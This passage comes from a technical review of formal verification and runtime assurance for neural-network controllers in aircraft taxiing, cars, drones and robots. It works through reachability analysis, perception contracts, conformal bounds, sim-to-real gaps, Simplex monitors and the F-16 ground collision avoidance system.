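They attribute the decline to the error added at every step. In this case, the analysis rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells after each command. If the grid covers 11 m on each side of the centre line, as the training images do, a cell is about 0.17 m wide. Rounding outwards by one cell per step then adds imaginary sideways movement of 0.17 m per second at 1 Hz and 17 m per second at 100 Hz, which is faster than the aircraft travels.

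For continuous control, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error band. CORA could then follow the continuous motion and round to cells less often. The researchers also checked that the aircraft stayed in the region where they had fitted the formula.

The error bands came from sampling, so the 84% is not yet proven. When the team tried to confirm the bands with two network verifiers, the verifiers timed out or hit an error on about 80% of the cells, even though one had up to 12 hours. Most of the remaining cells passed, but in a few the network's output exceeded the band by about 5%. Widening all the bands by 10% reduced the verified share from 84% to 83%, and the verifiers still could not settle most of the cells.

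### Treating misreadings as chance events

Păsăreanu and colleagues leave images out of the closed-loop model and keep only the network's errors. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one state with another. With headings grouped into three classes, the results were:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
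| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They made a similar table for five positions across the taxiway. Together with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion, these tables form a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on chance and the current state. The model checker PRISM computes the probability that the chain reaches an unsafe state, meaning that the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centre line or more than 35 degrees off course. Analysing 30 steps took less than 0.1 s, because the size of the model doesn't depend on the size of the network or the image.

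The first two steps can be calculated by hand. An aircraft on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, has a 27% chance of turning right unnecessarily, mostly because TaxiNet misclassifies its heading as left. It then has a 3.7% chance of turning right again. In the model, two turns to the same side exceed 35 degrees, which counts as failure, so the probability of failure by the second command is about 1%. The model probably overestimates this risk because it has only three headings, while real steering corrections are more gradual.

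The result depends on whether the images represent real operation and whether conditions stay the same. The rates are also estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, but the computation could not go beyond a horizon of four within two hours. Their calculation also gives zero probability to misreadings that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as right, but by the 3/n rule the true rate of that error could be as high as 0.14%.

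The model also draws a new error at every step, independently of earlier errors in the same state. Suppose low sun causes the network to misread one image in ten. If the errors were independent, the probability of ten misreadings in a row would be one in ten billion. But the sun stays low for many images, so the probability could be close to one in ten.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* (presented in October 2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues use ranges of probabilities instead of single values. Their guarantee adapts when deployment conditions differ from those in the original data. They tested the method on a synthetic perception model and on Mountain Car, so its value for a system like TaxiNet is still unknown.

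### A contract between perception and control

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the proof between components. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) give the simplest rule in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. If one component has property P whenever assumption A holds, and the rest of the system always satisfies A, then the whole system has P.

For taxiing, let p be the distance from the centre line, with the runway's edges at ±10 m. Suppose that every second the controller removes half of the offset it perceives. If perception is wrong by ε, the next position is

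p′ = p − 0.5(p + ε) = 0.5p − 0.5ε.

The perception contract guarantees an error of at most e = 2 m for every image taken on the runway. The control contract guarantees that if the aircraft is on the runway and the error is at most 2 m, the aircraft will still be on the runway a second later, because p′ is then at most 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 m. Together, the contracts guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway indefinitely and gets ever closer to the band within 2 m of the centre.

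Each contract depends on the other, because perception is reliable only while the aircraft is on the runway, and the aircraft stays there only if perception is reliable. Induction over time makes this circular argument valid. The aircraft starts on the runway, so its first estimate is good enough to keep it there for the second, and so on.

The tools in earlier sections can check the control contract, because it is a closed-loop claim with a bounded disturbance. The perception contract still has to hold for every possible image, and a single value of e measured on test data can be badly wrong.

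**Perception errors can depend on the state.** TaxiNet read the position correctly in 84% of images from the centre of the taxiway, but in only 25% from the far left and 36% from the far right. It placed 38% of the far-left images at the centre. In the example, if the aircraft is at 9 m and TaxiNet estimates 0, the error is −9 m, so p′ = 9 and the aircraft never steers back. TaxiNet's mean position error of only 1.2 m hides this problem, because just 9% of the test images came from the two outer positions.

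**Errors that persist.** If the error in the example alternates between +2 m and −2 m, the aircraft weaves about 0.7 m to each side of the centre, but if the error stays at +2 m, the aircraft settles 2 m off centre. The contract allows for both, but a team that tested the controller only with random noise would expect something like the weave. The offset can be larger with a real steering law. TaxiNet's mean heading error was 7.9 degrees, and under the law used by Katz, Corso and colleagues, a constant heading error of that size would hold the aircraft 4.7 m from the centre line. Some errors also grow, as when a robot estimates its position by adding up small movements, so no fixed e is valid for long.

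Hsieh and colleagues let both the size and the average of the error vary with the state. They divide the states into cells and fit a linear formula in each cell that predicts the network's average estimate from the true value. They then compute how far an estimate can be from that prediction before the controller breaks an invariant, in this case that the tracking error never grows. The resulting set of permitted estimates is safe by construction, and a program checker confirmed this for the controller's code.

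Hsieh and colleagues then measured how often the real network's estimates stay within the permitted set. They simulated an electric car that uses a lane-detection network on three types of road in two lighting conditions. With the finest division, over 90% of the estimates were permitted in several cells. Fewer were permitted near the centre of the lane, where the tracking error is almost zero and even a tiny misreading can make it grow. They consider this less of a problem because the car is well placed there, but the invariant remains unproved in those cells. Results for a robot driving between rows of crops were similar. Hsieh and colleagues warn that these percentages are not probabilities of safe driving, because they sampled states and conditions evenly, not in proportion to how often they occur on the road.

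*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* develops a theory of perception contracts and algorithms that learn them from a finite set of images. A learned contract may still fail on an image outside that set. The paper's test cases are a lane-tracking car and a crop-row robot.

### Contracts across perception, planning and control

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu use the example of a car that must stop within 3 s if a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and vehicle is that the car stops within 3 s whenever the classifier outputs "red", and engineers can split this contract between the braking software and the vehicle. The perception contract should be that the classifier outputs "red" for every image of a red light, but nobody can write that as a formal specification.

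They replace it with many small contracts. An algorithm groups nearby training images that have the same label, and a verifier checks that the network gives that label to every image within a certain distance of the group's centre. The proof for the car then applies only to images inside the verified regions, and a runtime monitor must detect any others. The traffic light was only an illustration, but the team had tried the method on handwritten digits and on ACAS Xu. It verified 177 regions for ACAS Xu, though in some of them it ruled out only particular wrong answers.

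With a planner in the loop, the contracts can divide a safety margin among the components. Suppose the planner keeps its path within 3 m of the centre line, the controller follows that path to within 1.5 m according to the estimated position, and the estimate is off by at most 2 m. The aircraft then stays within 6.5 m of the centre line, on a runway that extends 10 m to each side. Engineers could replace the planner without repeating the other proofs, as long as the new planner's path also stays within 3 m of the centre line.

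The assumptions must also match. If the controller can follow the path to within 1.5 m only on gentle curves, the planner must guarantee gentle curves. Adding the worst cases is pessimistic, because they may never occur together. If the perception error could reach 6 m, the total would be 10.5 m and the proof would fail, even if the real aircraft always stayed on the runway.

### Worst-case errors with Hamilton-Jacobi analysis

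In November 2025, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treated the perception error as an opponent. At every moment the opponent may choose any error within a bound, including one that persists or changes at the worst time. For taxiing, let l(x) = 10 − |p|, the distance to the nearest edge of the runway. The value of a state is the smallest l along the run when the opponent plays as well as possible:

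V(x, t) = min over all permitted errors of (min over the rest of the run of l).

If V is positive, no permitted sequence of errors can push the aircraft off the runway within the horizon. The solver starts at the end of the horizon and works backwards on a grid of states. For the simple steering law, it can compute the worst error at each grid point exactly. Solving for a 20 s horizon took at most 2 s on a graphics processor.

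Lin and colleagues took the error bounds from a test set of simulated runway images. The original controller keeps an aircraft safe if it starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and the bounds cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors. With bounds covering 99.7%, that controller can fail, but others with different steering gains remain safe. Controllers fail when they react too strongly to the estimated position and overcorrect for errors in it, or when they rely too much on the estimated heading and drift off the runway while apparently aligned with it.

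The worst-case analysis doesn't cover the remaining 0.32% of errors. If the errors were independent and the network processed ten images per second, a 20 s run of 200 images would have about a 47% chance of at least one error exceeding the bound. A single large error may well be harmless, but this proof can't show that it is.

In a second study, a rover drives in the dark, and its position error grows by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues included this growth in the bound and computed how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, which gave a rule for when to use the lights. For one controller, they also simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state with random errors, but these missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found.

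On a simplified rover problem, the method was less pessimistic than set-based reachability. The reachability tool NNV marked a volume of states as potentially unsafe that was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the volume the method marked. But the method still needs a grid over the states, and the grids in these studies had only three or four dimensions.

### Conformal bounds on the error

A bound that covers 99% of past errors may cover fewer than 99% of future ones. Conformal prediction corrects for this without assuming any particular distribution of errors. It computes the error on each of n calibration images and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and α = 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. If the next image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error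 has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the bound.

A control loop uses many images, so a guarantee for one image is too weak. If each image's error has a 1% chance of exceeding the bound, the chance that at least one of 20 errors exceeds it could be as high as 20%. Calibrating on whole runs solves this and allows for errors that persist from image to image. This method takes the largest error from each of 99 runs and uses the 95th smallest of these values as the bound. A new run then stays within the bound with a probability of at least 95%. If Hamilton-Jacobi analysis proves the loop safe for every error within that bound, the run is safe with at least the same probability.

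This guarantee applies to an average over runs, so the errors could exceed the bound almost every time the aircraft starts near the edge of the runway, if such starts are rare. The calibration runs also have to come from the same controller in the same conditions, because the controller's steering determines which images the camera takes next. Changing the steering gains therefore requires new runs.

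Conformal bounds, like ordinary testing, cannot practically establish very low failure rates, because a bound for a failure rate of α needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration runs.

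## Carrying a guarantee from the model to the machine

A closed-loop proof applies to equations of motion, which no machine follows exactly. The highway study found several mismatches between a written specification and a simulator, and a real car would add more.

### How a machine departs from its model

In the example from the reachability analysis, the plant x′ = 1.2x + u and the controller u = −0.8x give the closed loop x′ = 0.4x. Each row of the table changes one thing about the machine and leaves the controller unchanged.

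| Difference | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter: the plant grows by 30% per step, not 20% | x′ = 0.5x, so the state shrinks more slowly |
| Unmodelled dynamics: the plant has an extra term 0.1x³ | Little change near zero, but runs that start beyond about ±2.45 diverge |
| Delay: commands arrive one period late | The state oscillates and shrinks by only about 11% per step |
| Delay: commands arrive two periods late | The oscillation grows by about 10% per step |
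| Actuator limit: commands stay within ±0.8 | Runs that start beyond ±4 diverge |
| Sensor noise of up to 0.1 | The next state is off by up to 0.08 |
| Rounding: the computer rounds commands to the nearest 0.01 | The next state is off by up to 0.005 |

Noise and rounding only blur the result here, while a delay or a missing term can make a stable loop unstable.

### Adding a disturbance to the plant

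The usual remedy is to add an unknown term w to the plant model and prove the claim for every w within some bound. Suppose the next state is x′ = 0.4x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval from −r to r is invariant if no state in it can leave in one step, which requires 0.4r + 0.1 ≤ r. The smallest such r is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167.

Including w weakens the guarantee from every run converging to zero to every run approaching the band within 0.167 of zero. A requirement to stay within 0.15 then fails, and a tighter proof would not help, because a constant push of 0.1 would hold the state at 0.167. How much the guarantee weakens depends on the controller. If the loop shrank the state by only 10% per step, r would have to be 1. With commands limited to ±0.8, including w also reduces the range of starting states from which every run recovers, from ±4 to ±3.5.

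Delay is harder to treat as a disturbance because it causes larger errors when the state changes faster. Engineers can instead add the previous command to the model as another state variable, which makes the analysis larger.

The guarantee depends on the bound on w. If the real w can reach 0.2, the state can reach 0.333, far outside the band in the proof. A very generous bound avoids this problem, but any guarantee that can be proved with it may be too weak to be useful.

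### Enlarging the model until it contains the data

Conformance testing derives the bound from recorded measurements of the machine. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains that safety properties carry over from a model to a machine if and only if the model's reachable set contains the machine's at every step. Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real machine, so conformance testing has to use the recorded measurements instead.

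For the small example, engineers could record 99 runs and use the largest |x′ − 0.4x| they observe as the bound on w. As with the conformal bounds on perception error, a new run under the same conditions then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding that bound.

More complex models offer many ways to enlarge the sets. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) look for the model with the smallest reachable sets that still contain all the test data. They can also choose the controller in the same optimisation, because the model with the smallest error does not necessarily lead to the best control.

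In November 2026, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, presented one method for three kinds of conformance:

- Reachset conformance requires each measured output to lie in the model's reachable set for that moment.
- Trace conformance requires the model to be able to reproduce the whole sequence of outputs.
- Simulation conformance requires it to reproduce the measured states as well, step by step.

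Suppose that, in a model, an unknown push leaves a pendulum at an angle of either a or −a for two steps. A recording of a followed by −a passes the reachset check because both angles are reachable at each step, but it fails the trace check because no single push produces that sequence. Reachset conformance is enough for a claim that the outputs avoid unsafe values, but requirements that relate outputs at different times may need trace conformance.

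The user supplies the equations and the shapes of the uncertainty sets, and a linear program finds the smallest scaling factors that cover the recordings. On a simulated planar quadrotor, simulation conformance made the output sets 67% larger in each dimension than reachset conformance did.

With d scaling factors and n recordings, the model covers a new recording with an average probability of at least 1 − d/(n + 1). For a pendulum with five factors, 500 recordings give at least 95% coverage with near certainty, and raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 recordings.

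Lützow and colleagues also used measurements from a six-joint KUKA industrial arm. With 200 recordings of half a second each, the trace-conformant model covered 98% of new ones. At that rate, about 144 of the 7,200 half-seconds in an hour of operation would fall outside the model. The arm might behave safely in all of them, but a proof based on the model would not cover them. The guarantee also no longer holds if operating conditions change, such as when the arm carries a heavier load than in the recordings.

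### Learned models and measured gaps

Some motion, such as a car sliding sideways into a parking space, is too complicated for convenient equations. *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (Chung, Jung and colleagues, 2024) trains a ReLU network to predict a robot's path from the parameters of a manoeuvre. The researchers then run more manoeuvres to find the largest prediction errors, and they enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal by those amounts. If the prediction can be 5 cm off, for example, they treat a 60 cm gap as 50 cm. Finally, they compute which starting positions and parameters reach the goal without a collision.

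Dai and colleagues' certificates for learned quadrotor models had no such allowance. But Chung and colleagues assume that the largest error in their samples is the largest possible, whereas random sampling can show only that larger errors are rare.

The same approach works for a whole simulator. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) first finds a lower bound on the simulated robot's robustness, which is how well it meets its specification, and then an upper bound on the gap between the simulator and the real robot. If the robustness is at least 0.5 in simulation and the gap is at most 0.2, the real robustness is at least 0.3. Both bounds come from samples, so the conclusion is probabilistic.

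### Unlimited-time guarantees with rounded numbers

Designers can bound rounding errors in advance because they choose the number format. A fixed-point number with ten binary places is off by at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, but errors can build up over the thousands of operations in a network. VerSAILLE's proofs cover unlimited time but assume exact arithmetic.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE to handle errors in sensing, computation and actuation. Its example is a robot at distance p from a wall that chooses a forward speed v for the next T seconds. With exact arithmetic, the envelope 0 ≤ Tv ≤ p is safe. But at the wall the only permitted speed is zero, so any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because a robot that cannot reverse may creep forward a little in every period until it hits the wall.

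They treat this as a game between two players. Demon chooses the commands, and Angel chooses the errors and the behaviour of the environment. An envelope is robust if Demon always has a permitted command that stays safe whatever Angel does. The forward-only envelope fails this test, but one that lets the robot reverse passes it if the errors are small enough.

The method has three steps:

1. Check that the envelope is robust to errors up to a chosen bound.
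2. Verify that every command the network gives stays inside the envelope under every such error. This is again an open-loop property, so N3V can check it.
3. Use a tool called Daisy to generate fixed-point code whose rounding error stays within the bound.

In the robot example, the controller is v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), T is 1, and the distance reading and the speed may both be off by 0.25. At the wall, the controller commands −0.5, which moves the robot away. If the sensor wrongly reads 0.25, the command is about −0.256, and a speed error of 0.25 raises it to −0.006, which still barely moves the robot away. This tolerance allowed Daisy to use at most 17 bits per number instead of 32, which reduced the computing time from 68 machine cycles to 30.

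Teuber and colleagues applied the method to cruise control and to the two VerticalCAS networks that the earlier VerSAILLE study had proved safe.

| Case study | Verification, exact arithmetic | Verification, with errors | Code generation | Bits needed if all numbers use the same format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 32 |
| Cruise control, three possible accelerations | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 |
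| VerticalCAS, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 42 |
| VerticalCAS, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 42 |

The original envelope for continuous cruise control was not robust because it permitted states in which full braking only just avoids a crash, so slightly weaker braking would cause one. A revised envelope was proved safe and robust. The other networks choose from a short list of actions, and near the boundary between two choices any error can change the decision. The proof therefore has to show that both choices are safe there.

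Using different formats for different numbers saved only 2% to 6% of the bits in these case studies and hardly changed the computing time. The main benefit is that the unlimited-time guarantee now covers the code as well as the idealised network. The guarantee still assumes that the plant's equations are exact.

### A racing car with lidar

Running a verified controller on a real machine shows how it performs in those runs. To show that the guarantee holds on the machine, engineers also need evidence for the proof's assumptions, such as the bound on disturbances and the sensor model.

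In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) compared simulation, proof and track runs for the same controllers. Their small racing car drove through corridors at up to about 2.4 m/s. A network steered it using 21 distance readings from a lidar, a laser scanner that can return 1,081. The claim was that if the car started anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the corridor, it would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s, including during a right turn.

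They trained 12 such networks. Verisig verified seven, ran out of time on four, and crashed on one. It split the strip into pieces 0.2 or 0.5 cm wide, and each piece took between 1 and 2.5 hours on average. Only about a tenth of that time was spent on the network. Most of the difficulty came from the plant, especially the lidar model, because a ray may hit different walls depending on the car's position. With 41 rays, two of the 100 pieces did not finish within 24 hours, and with 61 rays verification failed.

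Each network then drove ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed. The table gives the results for the four networks that Ivanov and colleagues also simulated with missing lidar rays. DDPG and TD3 are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Network | Proof | Safe in simulation with five rays missing | Safe on track, surfaces covered | Safe on track, surfaces exposed |
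|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer | Verified, 0.2 cm pieces | 24% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer | Not verified | 51% | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer | Verified, 0.5 cm pieces | 75% | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer | Verified, 0.5 cm pieces | 83% | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Across all 12 networks, 109 of 120 runs were safe with the shiny surfaces covered, and 76 of 120 were safe with them exposed. The first network crashed in all ten runs with exposed surfaces, despite its safety proof. When a shiny surface reflects a ray away, the lidar registers open space where there is a wall, and the model did not include this error. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later treated these false gaps as adversarial noise.

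Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the real environment resembles the model, but their counts don't support this well. With the surfaces covered, the verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the others in 45 of 50, nearly the same rate. The track test was also less strict than the verified property, which required the car to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls, because a run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

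The effort needed to verify a network was a better guide to its safety in the runs than the verdict was. With the surfaces exposed, the five networks verified in 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 45 of 50 runs, while the two that needed 0.2 cm pieces were safe in 2 of 20. A network that reacts sharply to small changes in its input is harder to verify and probably copes worse with a faulty sensor. But the five safer networks were all trained with TD3 and the other two with DDPG, so the training algorithm may explain the difference.

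### Drones

In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for one small Crazyflie drone to overtake another on the way to a gate. The model has 12 state variables, and the other drone's acceleration may differ from the expected value by up to 0.1 m/s². Their certification method simulates a flight without disturbances, then bounds how far any disturbance could push the drone from that path over the next 15 steps. If the drone still overtakes safely in the worst case, the method certifies the starting state and a small region around it.

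In simulation, the policy succeeded from every sampled start in the certified set, compared with 89% of those in the larger set that the learning algorithm had marked as safe. On hardware, it succeeded from all 50 certified starting states, excluding a few crashes that the team attributed to low batteries and to daylight interfering with the motion-capture cameras that tracked the drones.

Excluding crashes caused by battery or tracking problems is reasonable when judging the policy, but a guarantee for the real drone would have to cover those problems or state their absence as a condition. Even with those crashes excluded, 50 successes put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 6%. The certificate also applies to a fixed sequence of commands, whereas the learned policy reacts to the drone's state during flight. The model treats each drone as a point that can immediately accelerate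 in any direction, although a real quadrotor has to tilt first.

The model alone can be hard to verify. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied neural controllers for a drone inspired by the gliding seeds of the plant Alsomitra. Training for robustness helped, but the drone's complex motion and the limits of the tools restricted how much they could verify.

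In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) address a gap between a controller's design and the program that runs. Their controller plans by optimisation, but an onboard computer may have to stop before it finds the best plan. They therefore analyse the individual optimisation steps together with the plant, using five steps per command for a planar quadrotor and eight for a pole on a cart. The case studies use equations of motion, with runs of up to 5 s.

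### Ground and legged robots

Chung and colleagues used their learned model to park a physical scale-model car by drifting it through a narrow gap. Two runs of the same plan took clearly different paths, but both reached the goal and avoided the obstacles. This comes closer to a guarantee for the machine than the racing car study does, because the plan allows for the measured difference between predicted and actual motion. The result still depends on the assumption that no manoeuvre produces a larger error than those sampled.

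*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) quantifies the remaining risk. On the Robotarium, a testbed of small wheeled robots, the team calculated a gap of 0.198 between simulation and reality from 600 observations. With 95% confidence, the probability that a new gap is smaller than this is at least 99.5%, which matches the 3/n rule. For a four-legged robot, the corresponding probability was 97%, which needs only about 100 observations.

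The remaining 3% is a large allowance for a walking robot, and it applies only to conditions like those in the sample. *Safe Control of Quadruped in Varying Dynamics via Safety Index Adaptation* (2024) adapts the safety condition when the robot's dynamics change. A fixed bound would have to cover the worst dynamics the robot might have, so it would restrict the robot's movements even in good conditions.

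## Runtime monitors, fallback controllers and formal driving rules

A system can safely use an unverified controller if a simpler, verified controller takes over in time. Engineers call this runtime assurance.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design, Simplex, combines an advanced controller, such as a neural network, with a fallback controller that does something simple, such as braking to a stop. Engineers verify the fallback but not the advanced controller. A monitor checks each command from the advanced controller and switches to the fallback before the system reaches a state where the fallback could no longer keep it safe.

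Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that making the advanced controller more complex does not make the safety proof harder, and that engineers can change that controller without repeating the proof. They add that there should still be some reason to trust the advanced controller itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for controllers built with foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots, because these models are far too big for today's closed-loop verification tools.

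### When to switch

The switching condition uses the fallback's safe region, S, a set of safe states that the plant never leaves while the fallback is in control. Switching only when the plant is about to enter an unsafe state would be too late, because a moving vehicle can't stop instantly.

Suppose the monitor checks the system every T seconds. It lets a command through only if every state that the plant could reach before the next check lies in S, whatever the disturbances. A plant that starts in S then stays there:

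- If the command passes, the plant is still in S at the next check.
- If the command fails, the fallback takes over from a state in S and keeps the plant in S.

The argument assumes nothing about how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so it would hold even for a network that produced random numbers.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, simulate a rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes that slow it by 1.6 m/s². It must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle. Braking from top speed takes another 0.2 m, and the team allows 0.01 m for obstacles that protrude between the distance sensors. The fallback controller therefore needs 0.41 m at top speed.

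The monitor checks every 0.1 s, during which the rover can travel 0.08 m. When the rover heads straight for an obstacle at top speed, the fallback must take over below 0.49 m. With a threshold of 0.41 m, the monitor might let a command through at 0.42 m. The rover would then be 0.34 m away at the next check and would stop only 0.14 m from the obstacle.

The simplest way to apply the condition is to shrink S by the furthest distance the state can move in one period and switch whenever the current state is outside the smaller set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique. The technique needs little computation but can overrule a network that is already braking. Simulating the proposed command for one period avoids this. If there are disturbances, the monitor has to compute a reachable set instead.

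Many plants have no convenient formula for S. For these plants, the monitor can simulate the fallback during operation and check that it keeps the plant out of all unsafe states and brings it to a known safe state, such as at rest or in a holding circle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulated manoeuvres may make the prediction more sensitive to noise.

### When to hand control back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Returning control to it automatically lets the system finish its task, but a car that does this too early may alternate between accelerating and braking hard, which wears out the machinery and is unpleasant for passengers.

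Phan and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away. The rover's network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which is 0.41 m plus the distance the rover can cover in five periods. For other plants, they simulate the network and return control only if it would not trigger another switch for some time. The choice of return condition affects performance but not safety, because the monitor still checks every command.

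Their architecture also retrains the network while the fallback is in control, using simulations of what the network's commands would have done. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, and the network received about 71,000 training updates. The team then tested the network from 1,000 starting points without the fallback. Before retraining, the network reached the target in 865 runs and gave a command that would have triggered the fallback in 100. After retraining, it reached the target in 970 runs and gave such a command in 8. Extending the original training by three million samples helped less.

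In a simulated artificial pancreas, a deliberately undertrained network commanded an unsafe insulin dose in all 1,000 test runs, but in none after retraining. The fallback controller can only switch off the pump, because no controller can remove insulin the patient has already received.

A network trained behind a monitor can come to depend on it. For an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unsafe command during training with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacements. The trained network still gave an unsafe command in all 1,000 tests. When they instead trained it on its own unsafe commands, with a large penalty, it gave none.

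### A fallback without a proof

Proving a fallback safe can be as difficult as verifying a controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check during operation:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends it to a complete plan, which should end in a situation that is safe indefinitely.
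3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the last safe plan.

If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, so mistakes by either controller can't make it unsafe. But a monitor that rejected every new plan would also guarantee this. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the monitor never intervenes if the advanced controller's commands always leave a way to safety and the fallback and monitor always find it.

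They tested the design on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The fallback was a set of ACAS Xu networks, which they adapted to several aircraft by having each one follow the advice about its closest neighbour. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 ft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
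| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced long detours, while the monitor let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended routes.

The aircraft model had no disturbances, and the aircraft had to follow one joint plan. Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so a single processor would simulate 15 aircraft only about 3.7 times faster. In the two seconds between decisions, it could simulate about seven seconds of flight. For seven ground robots with simpler dynamics, a reachability check that allowed for disturbances took only about 2 milliseconds.

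### Adjusting the command instead of switching

A control-barrier filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible. It takes the function h from a barrier certificate, described earlier, and solves a small optimisation problem in every period:

minimise (u − u_network)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

In the earlier braking example, a car moving at 20 m/s was 52 m from an obstacle and, with α equal to 1 per second, had to brake at 2 m/s² or harder. The filter leaves a network command to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged, but replaces a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² with braking at 2 m/s². The Robotarium, the robot testbed mentioned earlier, uses a filter of this kind. A Simplex monitor that checked every 0.5 s would also reject the acceleration, but would replace it with full braking at 5 m/s².

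Mehmood and colleagues object that the optimisation problem might have no solution at some step. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a solution always exists if h describes a set that the plant can always stay in despite its actuator limits. The braking example meets this condition because full braking is always permitted. For complex plants, the main difficulty is finding a large enough set. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller in case the filter finds no solution.

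*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier function to decide when to switch to a fallback controller. On a realistic model of a small electricity grid, the method kept a neural controller safe even when an attacker manipulated the controller's inputs, and it switched only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

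Some networks assign a probability to each action in a short list. For such networks, Prebet and colleagues describe a shield that picks the most probable action the proved control envelope permits. This uses more of the network's output than replacing its command with a fixed fallback.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-documented example of runtime assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots of fighter aircraft. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5g.

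In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in under ten seconds before the system pulled it out, less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in flight tests that ended in 2010. By the 3/n rule, this puts the failure rate below about 0.2% if the tests resembled real use. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it had saved four pilots. On an undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It says the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths that occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

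The F-35 has had the system since 2019. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel's F-16s would soon get it too.

The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. To find out how late the system could act, test pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 1,000 ft in that time.

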